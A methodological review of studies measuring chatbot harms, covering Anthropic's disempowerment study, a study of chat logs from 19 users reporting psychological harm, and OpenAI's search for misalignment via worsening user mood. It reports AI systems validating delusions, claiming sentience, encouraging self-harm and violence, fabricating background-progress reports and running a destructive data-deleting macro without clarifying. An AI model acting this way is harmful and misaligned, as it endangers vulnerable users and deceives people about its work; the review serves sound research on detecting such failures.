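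The results for authority projection also contain an obvious coding error. The researchers grouped 539 conversations by the role the user gave Claude. In the second most common group, users had placed themselves above Claude, for instance by making it call them "Master", which is the reverse of authority projection.

### From screening to summaries

The analysis had four stages:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a lightweight model, screened all the conversations. It removed purely technical work, simple factual questions and attempts at misuse, and had instructions to keep anything doubtful. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35%.
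2. Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model, rated these on all seven scales. If it found moderate or severe disempowerment potential, it also checked for actualized disempowerment.
3. Opus described the relevant behaviour in each conversation.
4. Clio, the tool used for *Values in the Wild*, grouped the descriptions and summarised each group.

The researchers excluded misuse because they don't want Claude to empower people with harmful aims. Excluding it makes sense for a study of autonomy, but the results don't measure how Claude treats those users.

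The summaries describe one group of severe cases in which users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them. Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" and treated technical glitches as evidence. In another group, Claude wrote complete romantic messages for users and told them how many hours to wait before sending them.

Opus then coded the summaries to estimate how common each pattern was. Moderate or severe reality distortion potential came mostly from Claude validating what users already believed, and rarely from outright invention. For value judgements, the most common pattern was Claude giving a verdict on someone's character, and for actions it was Claude writing a complete script. These estimates are rough because they assume that every conversation in a group has the features described in the group's summary. The researchers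 also found during development that summaries did not always describe the conversations accurately.

### Results for 12 to 19 December 2025

Severe reality distortion potential occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. Signs of actualized reality distortion appeared in 0.048%, and signs of actualized action distortion in 0.018%. The table lists these rates with the others. The mild and moderate rates were read from a chart in Anthropic's summary.

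| | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Actualized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe potential is rare, and moderate potential is more common. The researchers counted conversations with moderate or severe potential for each type of distortion, and found 7,200 for reality, 7,883 for value judgements and 13,172 for actions. Some conversations appear in more than one count, so between about 0.9% and 1.9% of all conversations had moderate or severe potential of some kind.

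Actualized action distortion was slightly more common than severe action distortion potential, so some of the regretted actions probably followed conversations that Opus had rated only moderate. The severity scale measures how much the user delegated, not how badly things turned out. A conversation is rated severe only if the user delegates many decisions across their life, but a user can regret sending a single message to a former partner.

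Sharma and colleagues regard the actualized rates as probable lower bounds, because many people who regret an action never tell the chatbot. This is reasonable if the coder wrongly flagged few conversations, but the evidence for that is thin. The researchers adjusted the instructions until the coder gave the right answers on "a handful" of real cases, and argued that an error-prone coder would have produced many obvious mistakes. But the rates are so low that even a few mistakes would matter. If the coder had wrongly flagged one conversation in 5,000, those mistakes would make up about 40% of the actualized reality distortion it found. The absence of actualized value judgement distortion in the results is also weak evidence that it doesn't occur, since a user would have to adopt a value from Claude and disown it within one conversation to be counted.

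The rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with about 5% for healthcare and for society and culture. The chart in Anthropic's summary shows a higher figure for relationships, about 9.5%. Software development made up around 40% of conversations and had very little disempowerment potential, which lowers the overall average.

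A conversation in which someone asks Claude what to text a date, whether to reply and how long to wait could be rated moderate, so the 8% is not a rate of harm. The coder found signs of actualized disempowerment in about 0.6% of conversations in the same domain.

### Users liked these conversations

Claude.ai users can give a reply a thumbs up or thumbs down, which sends the conversation to Anthropic. The researchers analysed 563,612 such conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, of which 79.8% had a thumbs up. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than this average on all three scales, and the pattern held in every domain.

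Approval was also above average for actualized reality distortion, which makes sense because people who have accepted a false belief don't know it is false. It was below average for actualized value judgement and action distortion, but the criteria for those two include regret, so low approval is nearly part of the definition. The result for value judgements is especially uncertain because the researchers found no real examples to test that coder on.

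These ratings don't show that users prefer disempowering replies to better ones, because the same users weren't asked to rate an alternative reply that prompted them to consider their own values. Users might have liked being told they were right, felt relieved that someone else had decided, or valued the practical help that came with the verdict.

Training a chatbot to win approval could nevertheless make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which scores replies by how much people would probably like them and which developers use in training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and checked whether selecting the highest-scoring replies increased the share of disempowering ones. Selection made little difference in either direction, so the preference model, which Anthropic had trained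 to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, neither reinforced users' apparent preference for disempowering conversations nor corrected for it.

### The rise over time

In the feedback data, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic's summary states near the start that the rate of potentially disempowering conversations "is increasing over time". The data don't support so broad a claim, because they cover only conversations that users chose to rate. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited period, so the researchers could not run the same comparison on them.

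The increase began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But rates rose over several months, and a change caused by the models alone should have appeared at once. A shift towards personal topics explains part of the increase, but rates also rose within the riskiest topics. Users may have become more willing to disclose their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started giving feedback.

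Better models could also have caused the increase indirectly. If Claude fails less often at ordinary tasks, fewer people send complaints about bad code, and personal conversations make up more of the remaining feedback. The monthly figures fit this explanation, since the share of thumbs up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, while software development's share of the feedback fell.

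### Why "within one level" is a lenient test

Sharma and colleagues compared Opus's ratings with human ratings on 50 English conversations from the feedback data. They deliberately included many that an earlier version of the coder had rated severe. One person rated each conversation on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus chose the same level in 74.29% of them and was within one level in 96.29%, leaving 13 ratings where it was further off.

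This was a better test than the one in *Values in the Wild*, where reviewers only approved or rejected the model's answers. But on a four-level scale, a margin of one level covers most of the scale. The table shows which ratings pass and how two poor coders would score.

| Human rating | Model ratings that pass | A coder that always says "mild" | A coder that never says "severe" but is otherwise right |
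|---|---|---|---|
| None | None, mild | Passes | Passes |
| Mild | None, mild, moderate | Passes | Passes |
| Moderate | Mild, moderate, severe | Passes | Passes |
| Severe | Moderate, severe | Fails | Passes, by saying "moderate" |

Opus's rating was within one level of the human's 96% of the time. A coder that picked levels at random would manage 62.5% if the human used all four levels equally often, and one that always answered "mild" would manage 90% if a tenth of the cases were severe. Opus did better than both, and its exact agreement of 74% is respectable for judgements like these. But the 96% is almost no evidence that Opus can tell severe cases from moderate ones, because a coder that rated every severe case as moderate could still score 100%.

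The study's main findings are about severe cases, and small errors in separating severe from moderate cases would change them greatly. Moderate reality distortion potential was about five times as common as severe. If Opus rated one in ten moderate conversations as severe, those errors would account for more than half of the reported 0.076% rate of severe cases. For action distortion, where severe cases are much rarer, the same error in one of every 50 moderate conversations could account for all of them. Rating severe conversations as moderate would instead lower the reported rates.

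The researchers could have dealt with much of this by publishing the full table of human ratings against model ratings. They give results for each scale but not for each level, and they report that action distortion was harder to code than the other scales. The instructions for coding action distortion are also inconsistent. Under them, writing a student's coursework counts only if the topic involves values, and then only as mild, but the examples of "moderate" include a complete case study written for a student.

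Even the full table would have left a lot of uncertainty. If the 50 conversations were evenly divided among the levels, each scale would have had about 12 severe cases. Even if Opus had identified all 12, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would have extended down to about 76%. Because only one person did the rating, nobody knows how often two people would have agreed, so Opus's 90 disagreements with the human could be mistakes or cases on which careful readers differ.

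### What the screen missed

Opus rated only the conversations Haiku kept, so the study misses any relevant ones that Haiku removed. To measure this loss, the researchers ran both models on 5,000 feedback conversations. Haiku removed 12.07% of those in which Opus found moderate or severe disempowerment potential or a moderate or severe amplifying factor. They therefore claim that the screen keeps almost 90% of relevant conversations. Haiku removed a larger share of the mild cases, so the mild rates are probably the most understated.

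The test can't reveal cases that both models missed, and shared blind spots are more likely because the two had similar instructions.

The feedback conversations also differed from ordinary ones. Haiku removed 78.4% of them, compared with about 93% of the December conversations, so its recall may have been different in December. The researchers could have checked by running Opus on a random sample of the 1.39 million conversations Haiku discarded. This would have taken more computing time, but nobody would have had to read private conversations.

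## Chat logs from 19 users who reported psychological harm

Moore and colleagues obtained chat logs from 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, and had a language model code every message. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Sharma and colleagues had a larger sample of 1.5 million conversations, but could learn almost nothing about what happened to the people in them.

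The researchers wanted to understand "delusional spirals", long exchanges in which a user's false beliefs and the chatbot's replies reinforce each other. In one log, a user claimed to have invented a way to travel faster than light, and the chatbot compared them to Einstein. Another user showed the chatbot articles that cast doubt on its supposed sentience. The chatbot dismissed the articles and persuaded the user that their discovery had put them in danger. A third user, who believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient machines, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

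### Recruiting by reported harm

The researchers found participants through a survey and a support organisation, and included some people whose stories had already appeared in the press. SPIRALS, the Stanford project behind the study, uses its website to invite people who have had a harmful experience with a chatbot to share transcripts. According to Futurism, many of the logs came from the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people affected by such experiences.

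Collecting logs from users who reported harm is an efficient way to find serious cases. In the Claude study, about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. At that rate, a random sample of 4,761 conversations would contain three or four such cases, and perhaps none of them would have harmed the user.

Participants had to report harm to take part, so the sample of 19 can't show how common such harm is. Nobody knows how many other users had similar conversations and were fine. The Human Line Project's founder told Futurism that the findings match the 350 cases submitted to his group. That suggests the 19 resemble other people who sought help, but the group also supplied logs for the study, so this isn't fully independent confirmation.

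The study also has no comparison group. It reports how often chatbots told these users that their ideas had cosmic importance, but not how often chatbots say such things to people who are not harmed. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their codes describe what happened to their participants and cannot be used to tell a delusional log from an ordinary one. Applying the same codes to a few thousand WildChat conversations would have provided a rough baseline.

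Logs also rarely show how an episode felt or how it ended. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) studied both in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* by interviewing nine people who said they had been through such an episode.

### From 53 codes to 28

The codebook began with 53 codes. The researchers reduced it to 28 over three rounds of coding by both people and a language model, with psychiatric input. Of these, 18 describe the chatbot's messages and 10 describe the user's.

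Only some of the 18 codes describe value misalignments. Claiming to be sentient undermines truthfulness, and explaining how to hurt someone is a more serious misalignment. But other codes cover discouraging self-harm, which a chatbot should do, and restating what the user has said, which is harmless in moderation.

The code definitions have long lists of exclusions. The code for delusional thinking covers beliefs that are impossible or extremely implausible, provided the speaker seems to mean them. It excludes fiction, games, jokes, common religions and astrology. Nearly every code also excludes language that isn't between the user and the chatbot, so a love poem the chatbot drafts for the user to send to someone else doesn't count as the chatbot expressing romantic interest.

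The researchers had the most trouble with role-play. They revised the model's instructions many times to help it distinguish role-play from participants' real beliefs. Participants can also move from one to the other within a log. One began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

### Scores and cut-offs

For each code, the model coder explained whether the target message fitted the definition, quoted the words that supported its decision and gave a score from 0 to 10. A score of 0 meant clearly absent, 5 borderline and 10 unmistakable. The researchers then converted each score to yes or no. A yes required a score of at least 7 for 16 codes and at least 9 for the other 12, which included all eight codes about suicide, self-harm and violence.

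*DelusionEval*, a follow-up study by Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), explains that the team chose the cut-offs to maximise precision. That makes sense for a study that counts rare events, because a few hundred false alarms among 391,562 messages could outnumber the real cases. It would be a poor choice for a system that alerts crisis staff, because they would not see a message about suicide that scored eight.

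### The test on 560 messages

To check the model, the researchers took, for each code, ten messages it had flagged and ten drawn at random, 560 in all. Seven co-authors rated the messages, three to a message, without seeing the model's answers. Fleiss' kappa among the three raters was 0.613. Cohen's kappa between the model and the majority of the raters was 0.566, and they agreed 77.9% of the time.

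The appendix gives separate results for the two halves of the sample, and these are more informative than the totals.

| | All 560 messages | 280 chosen from the model's positives | 280 drawn at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 299 | 250 | 49 |
| Flagged by the human majority | 191 | 166 | 25 |
| Flagged by both | 183 | 164 | 19 |
| Precision | 61% | 66% | 39% |
| Recall | 96% | 99% | 76% |
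| Same answer | 77.9% | 68.6% | 87.1% |
| Kappa, model and human majority | 0.566 | 0.264 | 0.448 |
| Kappa among the human raters | 0.613 | 0.444 | 0.555 |

(The model flagged only 250 of its own 280 positives, presumably because the researchers raised some cut-offs after drawing the sample.)

Both kappas are higher for the whole sample than for either half. Mixing likely cases with random messages tends to raise kappa, so the whole-sample figure of 0.566 depends partly on mixing the halves equally. The model's kappa of 0.448 on the random half better indicates how it performed on the log.

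The 96% recall is nearly circular because half the sample was messages the model had already found. Among the random messages, the model missed six of the 25 that most of the human annotators flagged.

The random half also suggests that the model flags too many messages. It flagged 49, about twice the 25 that the human majority flagged. For all but two codes, the study's percentages come directly from the model, so they are probably too high on average. With so few messages, the ratio could easily be closer to 1.5 or 3, and it differs greatly between codes.

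### Agreement code by code

The table lists 13 of the 28 codes, each tested on 20 messages. All but the suicide code describe the chatbot's messages.

| Code | Flagged by the model | Of these, confirmed by humans | Kappa, model and humans | Kappa among humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses romantic interest | 12 | 11 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Claims or implies sentience | 14 | 13 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Metaphysical themes | 14 | 13 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
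| User expresses suicidal thoughts | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Endorses a delusion | 12 | 9 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Facilitates violence | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Facilitates self-harm | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Discourages violence | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Misrepresents its abilities | 14 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Ascribes grand significance | 13 | 4 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Expresses platonic affinity | 6 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
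| Claims that others admire the user | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.11 |
| Explains away counterevidence | 0 | – | – | −0.07 |

The paper reports inconsistent kappas for the code "misrepresents its abilities". The discussion of limitations gives 0.08 for the model and 0.45 for the humans, while the appendix tables give 0.25 and 0.38. The counts in the appendix produce a kappa of 0.25 for the model, so the figures in the discussion may come from an earlier round of coding. Agreement is poor in both versions, and the model applied this code to 83,342 messages.

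Comparing the last two columns helps show whether the problem lies in the model's instructions or in the definition of the code. On facilitating violence, the human raters agreed almost perfectly with one another but rejected seven of the model's ten flags, so people evidently understood the definition and the model needed better instructions. On grand significance, the raters disagreed with one another, and none of the 20 messages got three votes in favour. Better instructions for the model won't help much there until the researchers settle what the code means.

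These kappas are very imprecise. By the standard error formula used earlier, the 95% interval for the model's 0.30 on facilitating violence runs from below zero to about 0.7. The model flagged 6,145 messages in the logs for explaining away counterevidence, but the test is even less informative about this behavior because neither the model nor the human majority found any cases in the 20 test messages.

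When the researchers reviewed examples where the model disagreed with the human majority, they sometimes sided with the model. In one message, the chatbot tells the user "I feel your feet on the Earth". Two of the three raters decided that this did not misrepresent the chatbot's abilities, but the researchers later thought that it probably did. In another case, all three raters decided that a message was not a reflective summary, but the researchers thought it might well be one. They suggest that models may be better than people at spotting some features. If so, part of the measured disagreement is human error, but a handful of reviewed cases is too few to show how much.

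Moore and colleagues recommend using their model coder only for broad statistics or to select messages for people to read. The table supports that advice, but it also suggests that some of the statistics are more trustworthy than others. The finding that chatbots claimed to be sentient is among the more trustworthy, because the code for it worked well. The finding that chatbots told users in 3.6% of messages that others admired them is less so, because the model coder flagged only two messages for this in the test and was wrong both times.

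### Reading every message about suicide and violence

Two of the researchers read every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, the two most serious user codes. They settled disagreements by discussion and confirmed 69 of 81 messages as suicidal thoughts (85.2%) and 82 of 133 as violent thoughts (61.7%). They used only the confirmed messages in their analysis.

The review also shows that a test on 20 messages can give only a rough estimate of precision. The two codes looked equally good in the test, with eight of ten flags confirmed for each, but the full reading showed that more than a third of the flags for violent thoughts were wrong. Eight confirmed flags out of ten is quite compatible with a true precision of 62%, but anyone who relied on the test would have reported about 24 too many violent messages.

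Full review covers only flagged messages, so no one read any message that alluded to suicide in a euphemism the model missed. Moore and colleagues name euphemism as a weakness of such tools. Full review is also practical only when a code is rare. Two people can read 214 messages in a day or so, but not the 50,613 flagged as the chatbot claiming to be sentient.

The researchers did not give two rare chatbot codes the same treatment, which is harder to understand. The model flagged 179 messages for facilitating violence and 106 for facilitating self-harm. These codes describe the chatbot's own failures, and the 285 messages are not many more than the two researchers had already read.

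### Sycophancy and claims of sentience

On average, the chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages, and more than 45% of all messages showed signs of delusion. Chatbots claimed or implied they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs.

The paper describes several of these figures as shares of all messages, but its appendix shows that they are averages of the participants' individual rates, weighted equally. These averages can differ from pooled shares because the logs vary so much in length. One contains 121,415 messages, almost a third of the total. Five participants gave a single conversation each, presumably the one they thought mattered most. Those five conversations contain less than 1% of the messages but carry more than a quarter of the weight in the average. If about half of all messages came from the chatbots,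 the pooled share of chatbot messages that claimed sentience would be about 26%. Both figures are valid, but the average better describes a typical participant.

"Sycophancy" here is also broader than flattery. The most common code in the group is positive affirmation (such as "You're on the right track"), which the model assigned to 65% of chatbot messages on average. The paper and the team's latest summary both call reflective summary, at 36.3%, the most common sycophantic code. But it ranks third by the averages in the paper's appendix, behind positive affirmation and grand significance (37.5%), and second by number of messages, behind positive affirmation. Grand significance is a better measure than the 70% figure of how often the chatbots said something a sensible friend would not, but it is one of the least reliable codes.

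The code for sentience is broad too. It includes any emotion the chatbot attributes to itself, so "I love you" counts even if the chatbot says nothing about being conscious. Romantic role-play will produce many such messages. This breadth may be reasonable, since the researchers think belief in the chatbot's inner life led to many of the other delusions, but it means the 21.2% of messages with this code include expressions of emotion as well as claims to be conscious.

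The paper gives two figures for romantic interest. In one passage, all 19 logs contained messages expressing it, while in another, 15 of the 19 participants expressed it. The latest summary uses 15. According to the appendix, 15 participants had at least five such messages, which likely explains the discrepancy, since the other four may have had only a few.

### Did the chatbot's behaviour prolong the conversations?

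Moore and colleagues report that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within the next three messages. To get the baseline, they took a code's overall rate, p, and calculated the chance of seeing it at least once in three messages as if each message were independent:

baseline = 1 − (1 − p)³

The model flagged 45,086 chatbot messages for romantic interest, or 11.5% of all messages, which gives a baseline of about 31%. Multiplying that probability by 7.4 would put it above 100%, so the 7.4 must be an odds ratio, as the caption of the paper's figure indicates. It corresponds to a rise from about 31% to about 77%, which means the chatbot was about two and a half times as likely to respond this way as at baseline.

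Some of that increase would occur even if neither the user nor the chatbot influenced the other. Romantic messages come in clusters, so any message in a romantic conversation is likely to have romantic messages nearby, whoever started it.

The study also reports that after a romantic message, conversations went on for more than twice as long as after other messages. The researchers fitted a regression for each code:

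log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (code present) + β₂ × (fraction of conversation completed) + error

The number of messages remaining is the conversation's total length multiplied by the fraction still to come. Once the regression holds that fraction fixed, β₁ mostly measures whether messages with the code come from longer conversations. It can't show whether a chatbot's declarations of love keep people talking or whether long conversations eventually turn romantic. Moore and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities in their abstract, though they lean towards the first when discussing chatbot "tactics".

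### Replies to users in crisis

After a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot acknowledged the painful feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9%, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. After a user expressed violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested he try to resurrect her first, and endorsed retribution if he still wanted it afterwards.

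The March version of the paper gives two rates for encouragement of violence, 17% of cases in the text and 33.3% in the figure caption. The latest summary also gives 33.3%. The 17% looks like the rate of discouragement copied into the wrong sentence.

All these percentages estimate how often at least one such message appeared among the next three, so they aren't shares of replies. They also come from very few people, since only two participants sent five or more violent messages and three sent five or more suicidal ones. In Futurism's report, lead author Jared Moore calls these conversations "edge cases" within the group, though he finds the failures "obviously concerning".

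A bigger problem is that people checked only the users' side of these exchanges. The model alone classified whether the chatbot had encouraged or discouraged violence, and in the test human raters confirmed only three of ten flags for each label. If the same precision applied here, the roughly 27 cases of encouragement would shrink to about eight. The true number is probably higher, because real cases must be more common just after a violent message than elsewhere in the logs. The true rate of discouragement may also be even lower than the low rate reported. Reading the replies to the 151 violent messages could have settled both questions.

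The chatbots clearly failed in some of these cases, as the AI girlfriend example shows. One such reply may be enough reason for a developer to act. But the 33.3% should not be quoted as a measured rate, even for these 19 users.

### Replaying the logs to newer models

The logs mostly record conversations with GPT-4o, which is no longer a current model. *DelusionEval* tested newer models on 589 excerpts from 18 of the participants, having them answer each user message given the original conversation up to that point. Other teams have run similar tests with simulated users.

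The result for GPT-4o shows how selection inflates a rate. In the chosen stretches, 86.2% of the original replies showed the delusional behaviours the researchers were looking for. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same histories, the figure was 50.3%. They had picked those stretches because the original replies were bad, so new replies were bound to look better on average. Selection may not explain the whole gap, because the original chatbot may also have had instructions or memories of earlier conversations that the replay lacked.

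OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 showed the same behaviours in 15.6% of replies, but longer conversation histories made the results worse. Across the evaluation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages, an increase that a test with short conversations would miss.

*DelusionEval* reuses the original study's codes and cut-offs and repeats its kappa of 0.566, which measures how well a model coded replies in the original logs. Newer models phrase their replies differently, with more disclaimers and refusals, so the coding model's accuracy on those replies needs to be tested separately.

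### Excerpts that users choose to post

Some users publish their harmful exchanges, so researchers can also collect these without requesting logs. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) draws on Reddit posts by users of Replika, a companion chatbot. It sorts the chatbot's harmful behaviour into 13 types in six categories, including harassment, and distinguishes four roles an AI system can play in causing harm.

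Some of its types have no equivalent in the delusion study, including replies that ignore what a user has said about their feelings and replies that dismiss those feelings. Motnikar and colleagues coded similar faults in the careers chatbot as dismissiveness. These faults may hurt more in a companion chatbot, because the user came for emotional support and had reason to expect it.

Both collections depend on what users consider worth reporting, but Reddit users select more narrowly. Most participants in the delusion study shared many conversations, including dull ones, and the researchers looked for the faults. A Reddit user picks a single exchange and decides where it begins and ends, so the excerpt may leave out the message that provoked a cruel reply. Replika users also often test how the chatbot responds to morally or legally doubtful scenarios, so some posts are closer to amateur red-teaming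 than to ordinary conversation.

Users are also more likely to post faults they recognise at once, such as insults from a companion chatbot, which are easy to show in a screenshot. A user whose chatbot has spent three months agreeing that they discovered a new branch of mathematics has no reason to complain while they still believe it, and anything they post will probably be about the discovery. The donated logs contain such cases because the users, or people close to them, later recognised that something had gone wrong.

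Even when coders agree on how to classify posted excerpts, the share in each category reflects only what people post. A type of behaviour that makes up a fifth of the excerpts could be rare in use but shocking, or so common that most users have stopped mentioning it. Excerpts are easy to collect and can come from thousands of people instead of 19, so they are well suited to compiling a list of faults. Researchers who want to see how a fault develops over weeks need the whole log.

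## ChatGPT conversations searched by changes in the user's mood

Moore and colleagues relied on people who believed a chatbot had harmed them. OpenAI has tried to find failures in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, including failures the users never noticed, by looking for places where the user's mood gets worse. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes the method and seven of the failures it found.

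The method assumes that people react when a chatbot lets them down, even if they don't complain. For example, someone who wants advice about a difficult situation may keep chatting but sound more and more discouraged. Looking for mood changes can find more cases than looking for explicit objections, but mood changes are harder to interpret.

### From a change of mood to a diagnosis

The coders are reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in text before answering), which Sheahan calls AI judges. They read stored conversations from users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. When a judge finds that a user's mood has worsened, it checks whether ChatGPT did anything misaligned that might explain the change. It describes what went wrong, quotes evidence from the conversation and notes the apparent effect on the user. Judges also score the severity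 of each problem from 0 (no misalignment) to 7. Models then group the diagnoses to find common themes. OpenAI has run this process on millions of conversations in several languages.

The judges receive no list of failures, so they can report faults that nobody has thought of. Huang and colleagues also worked without a codebook, but Sheahan's judges have the more specific task of explaining why a particular user became unhappy.

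The drawback is that the judge decides what "misaligned" means. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) asked an OpenAI model a similarly open question about replies from four companies' chatbots. They warn that the judge may have favoured OpenAI's models. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

### The Model Spec as a coding standard

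OpenAI compares the diagnoses with its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. Users can't override the rules with the most authority, but they can override those with the least, called guidelines, even implicitly. For example, asking ChatGPT to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. A coder therefore has to know what the user asked for before deciding whether a reply violates the Spec.

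A written standard lets outsiders dispute a verdict, which they can't do when a judge relies on its own idea of misalignment. But OpenAI writes this standard and changes it over time. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of what the models do. Some violations may therefore be things OpenAI hasn't yet trained its models to avoid, and violation rates from different years may not be comparable.

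The Spec also leaves room for interpretation. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged whether 5,000 replies complied with the Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the replies, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and OpenAI's o3 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of replies, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. The researchers found that most disagreements came from different readings of the rules, not from carelessness. In one case, the judges disagreed about what counted as factual and reliable in a home-school curriculum for a religious family.

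More specific instructions seem to help model graders. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, wrote 596 test prompts covering 225 clauses of the Spec and gave each prompt a short note on what compliance would mean. They found that these notes made the model grader more accurate. A judge that searches real conversations for unknown failures can't have such notes, because nobody knows beforehand what it will find.

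One of Sheahan's seven examples probably didn't violate the Spec. A user asked ChatGPT to polish increasingly desperate messages asking another person for money, and ChatGPT wrote a request for a gift card. The judge identified a common pattern in romance scams. Sheahan considers this a possible breach of OpenAI's usage policy by the user rather than a clear fault in the model. OpenAI might have missed this conversation if it had searched only for Spec violations.

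### False progress reports and a destructive macro

In another conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times. The user waited several hours, asked it to go faster and asked where the finished work was. ChatGPT then contradicted its earlier reports and admitted that it couldn't do the work. The judge inferred from these contradictions that ChatGPT had made up the progress, which violates the Spec's honesty rules.

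The user's frustration drew attention to the conversation, but the evidence is in ChatGPT's messages, so a second coder could check the diagnosis. To reach the same diagnosis from the first promise alone, a coder would have needed to know that ChatGPT couldn't work between messages.

Once developers know about such a failure, they can define it and count it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used a model grader to count false claims of background work in ChatGPT conversations from March 2026. They found them in 8.3 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.4, compared with 16.0 for the earlier GPT-5.2.

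In the other example, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether to delete whole rows or only the cells in particular columns. ChatGPT assumed whole rows and supplied the code without checking with the user or suggesting a backup. The user ran it, then came back surprised and annoyed that all their data was gone.

This diagnosis depends much more on the user's reaction. A careful coder might have spotted the ambiguity in the request, but only the user could say which meaning they intended and what the macro had destroyed. Sheahan notes that the fault would have been hard to detect without that feedback.

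Sheahan calls a reply that caused someone to lose their data a minor violation of the Spec's advice to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions. That seems lenient given the harm. The Spec gives a similar case as an example of a serious type of risk, in which a user asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and it deletes all the files. Sheahan doesn't publish the judges' severity scores for the seven examples, so readers can't tell whether the scale measures how badly a reply broke the rules or how much damage it did.

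### What "twice as likely" means

The main evidence for the method is that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely as others to contain Model Spec violations. Sheahan doesn't report how common violations were in either group, or how often moods worsened. If 1% of other conversations contained a violation, about 2 of every 100 conversations the search picked out would contain one. If 20% did, about 40 of every 100 would.

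Even with a doubled rate, the search also misses most violations unless worsening moods are very common. If the user's mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and these are twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they include only about 18% of the conversations with violations. This isn't a great problem for a method that looks for new kinds of failure, since a common failure will upset at least some users. But because the search can miss so many violations, the number of diagnoses can't be used to estimate prevalence.

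The doubling may also have causes other than bad replies upsetting users. Long conversations give moods more time to worsen and ChatGPT more chances to break a rule, and Sheahan doesn't say whether the comparison allowed for length. A judge may also be more likely to report a violation after reading an angry message. OpenAI could test this by hiding the users' later messages from the judge and counting how many of the violations it still found, though the judge would then miss some genuine ones, such as the macro.

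As another check, Sheahan points out that the diagnoses reproduced known differences between models. GPT-5's problems involved tone more often than GPT-4o's did, which matches public complaints that GPT-5 was less warm. GPT-5.1 was better at following instructions. These results suggest that the judges can read users' complaints correctly. They are weaker evidence about how the judges handle faults that users don't notice, because those faults are unlikely to appear on social media either.

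### How well the judges did

OpenAI tested three of its models as judges on a separate set of conversations, which mixed real ones with some from human red-teaming and contained more bad behaviour than ordinary use. The score was F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A judge that finds every real case and raises no false alarms has an F1 of 1. F1 falls sharply if either precision or recall is low. A judge with 50% precision and 75% recall scores 0.60.

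GPT-5 scored higher than o3, and o3 higher than o1, mainly because the stronger models missed fewer cases. Their severity scores were also closer to those of human experts. Letting a judge reason for longer also brought its severity scores closer to the experts', but by less. Sheahan concludes that o1, released about a year earlier, was not good enough for this kind of audit and that future models should do better.

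The ranking is useful, but the F1 scores don't apply to ordinary conversations, where precision is lower because real cases are rarer. A judge that finds 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations has an F1 of 0.86 if half the conversations are real cases, but 0.24 if 1% are.

Sheahan also doesn't report how many experts supplied the labels or how often they agreed. This matters most for severity, where two experts might easily give the same reply a 3 and a 5. If the experts often differed, a judge that matched their scores closely might have learned these particular experts' preferences more than how serious the faults were.

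### Users who are pleased, silent or upset about something else

A search for worsening moods tends to miss harmful replies that users like. In the Claude study, users gave potentially disempowering conversations more approval than average. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, points out that users may not recognise when a model has manipulated them.

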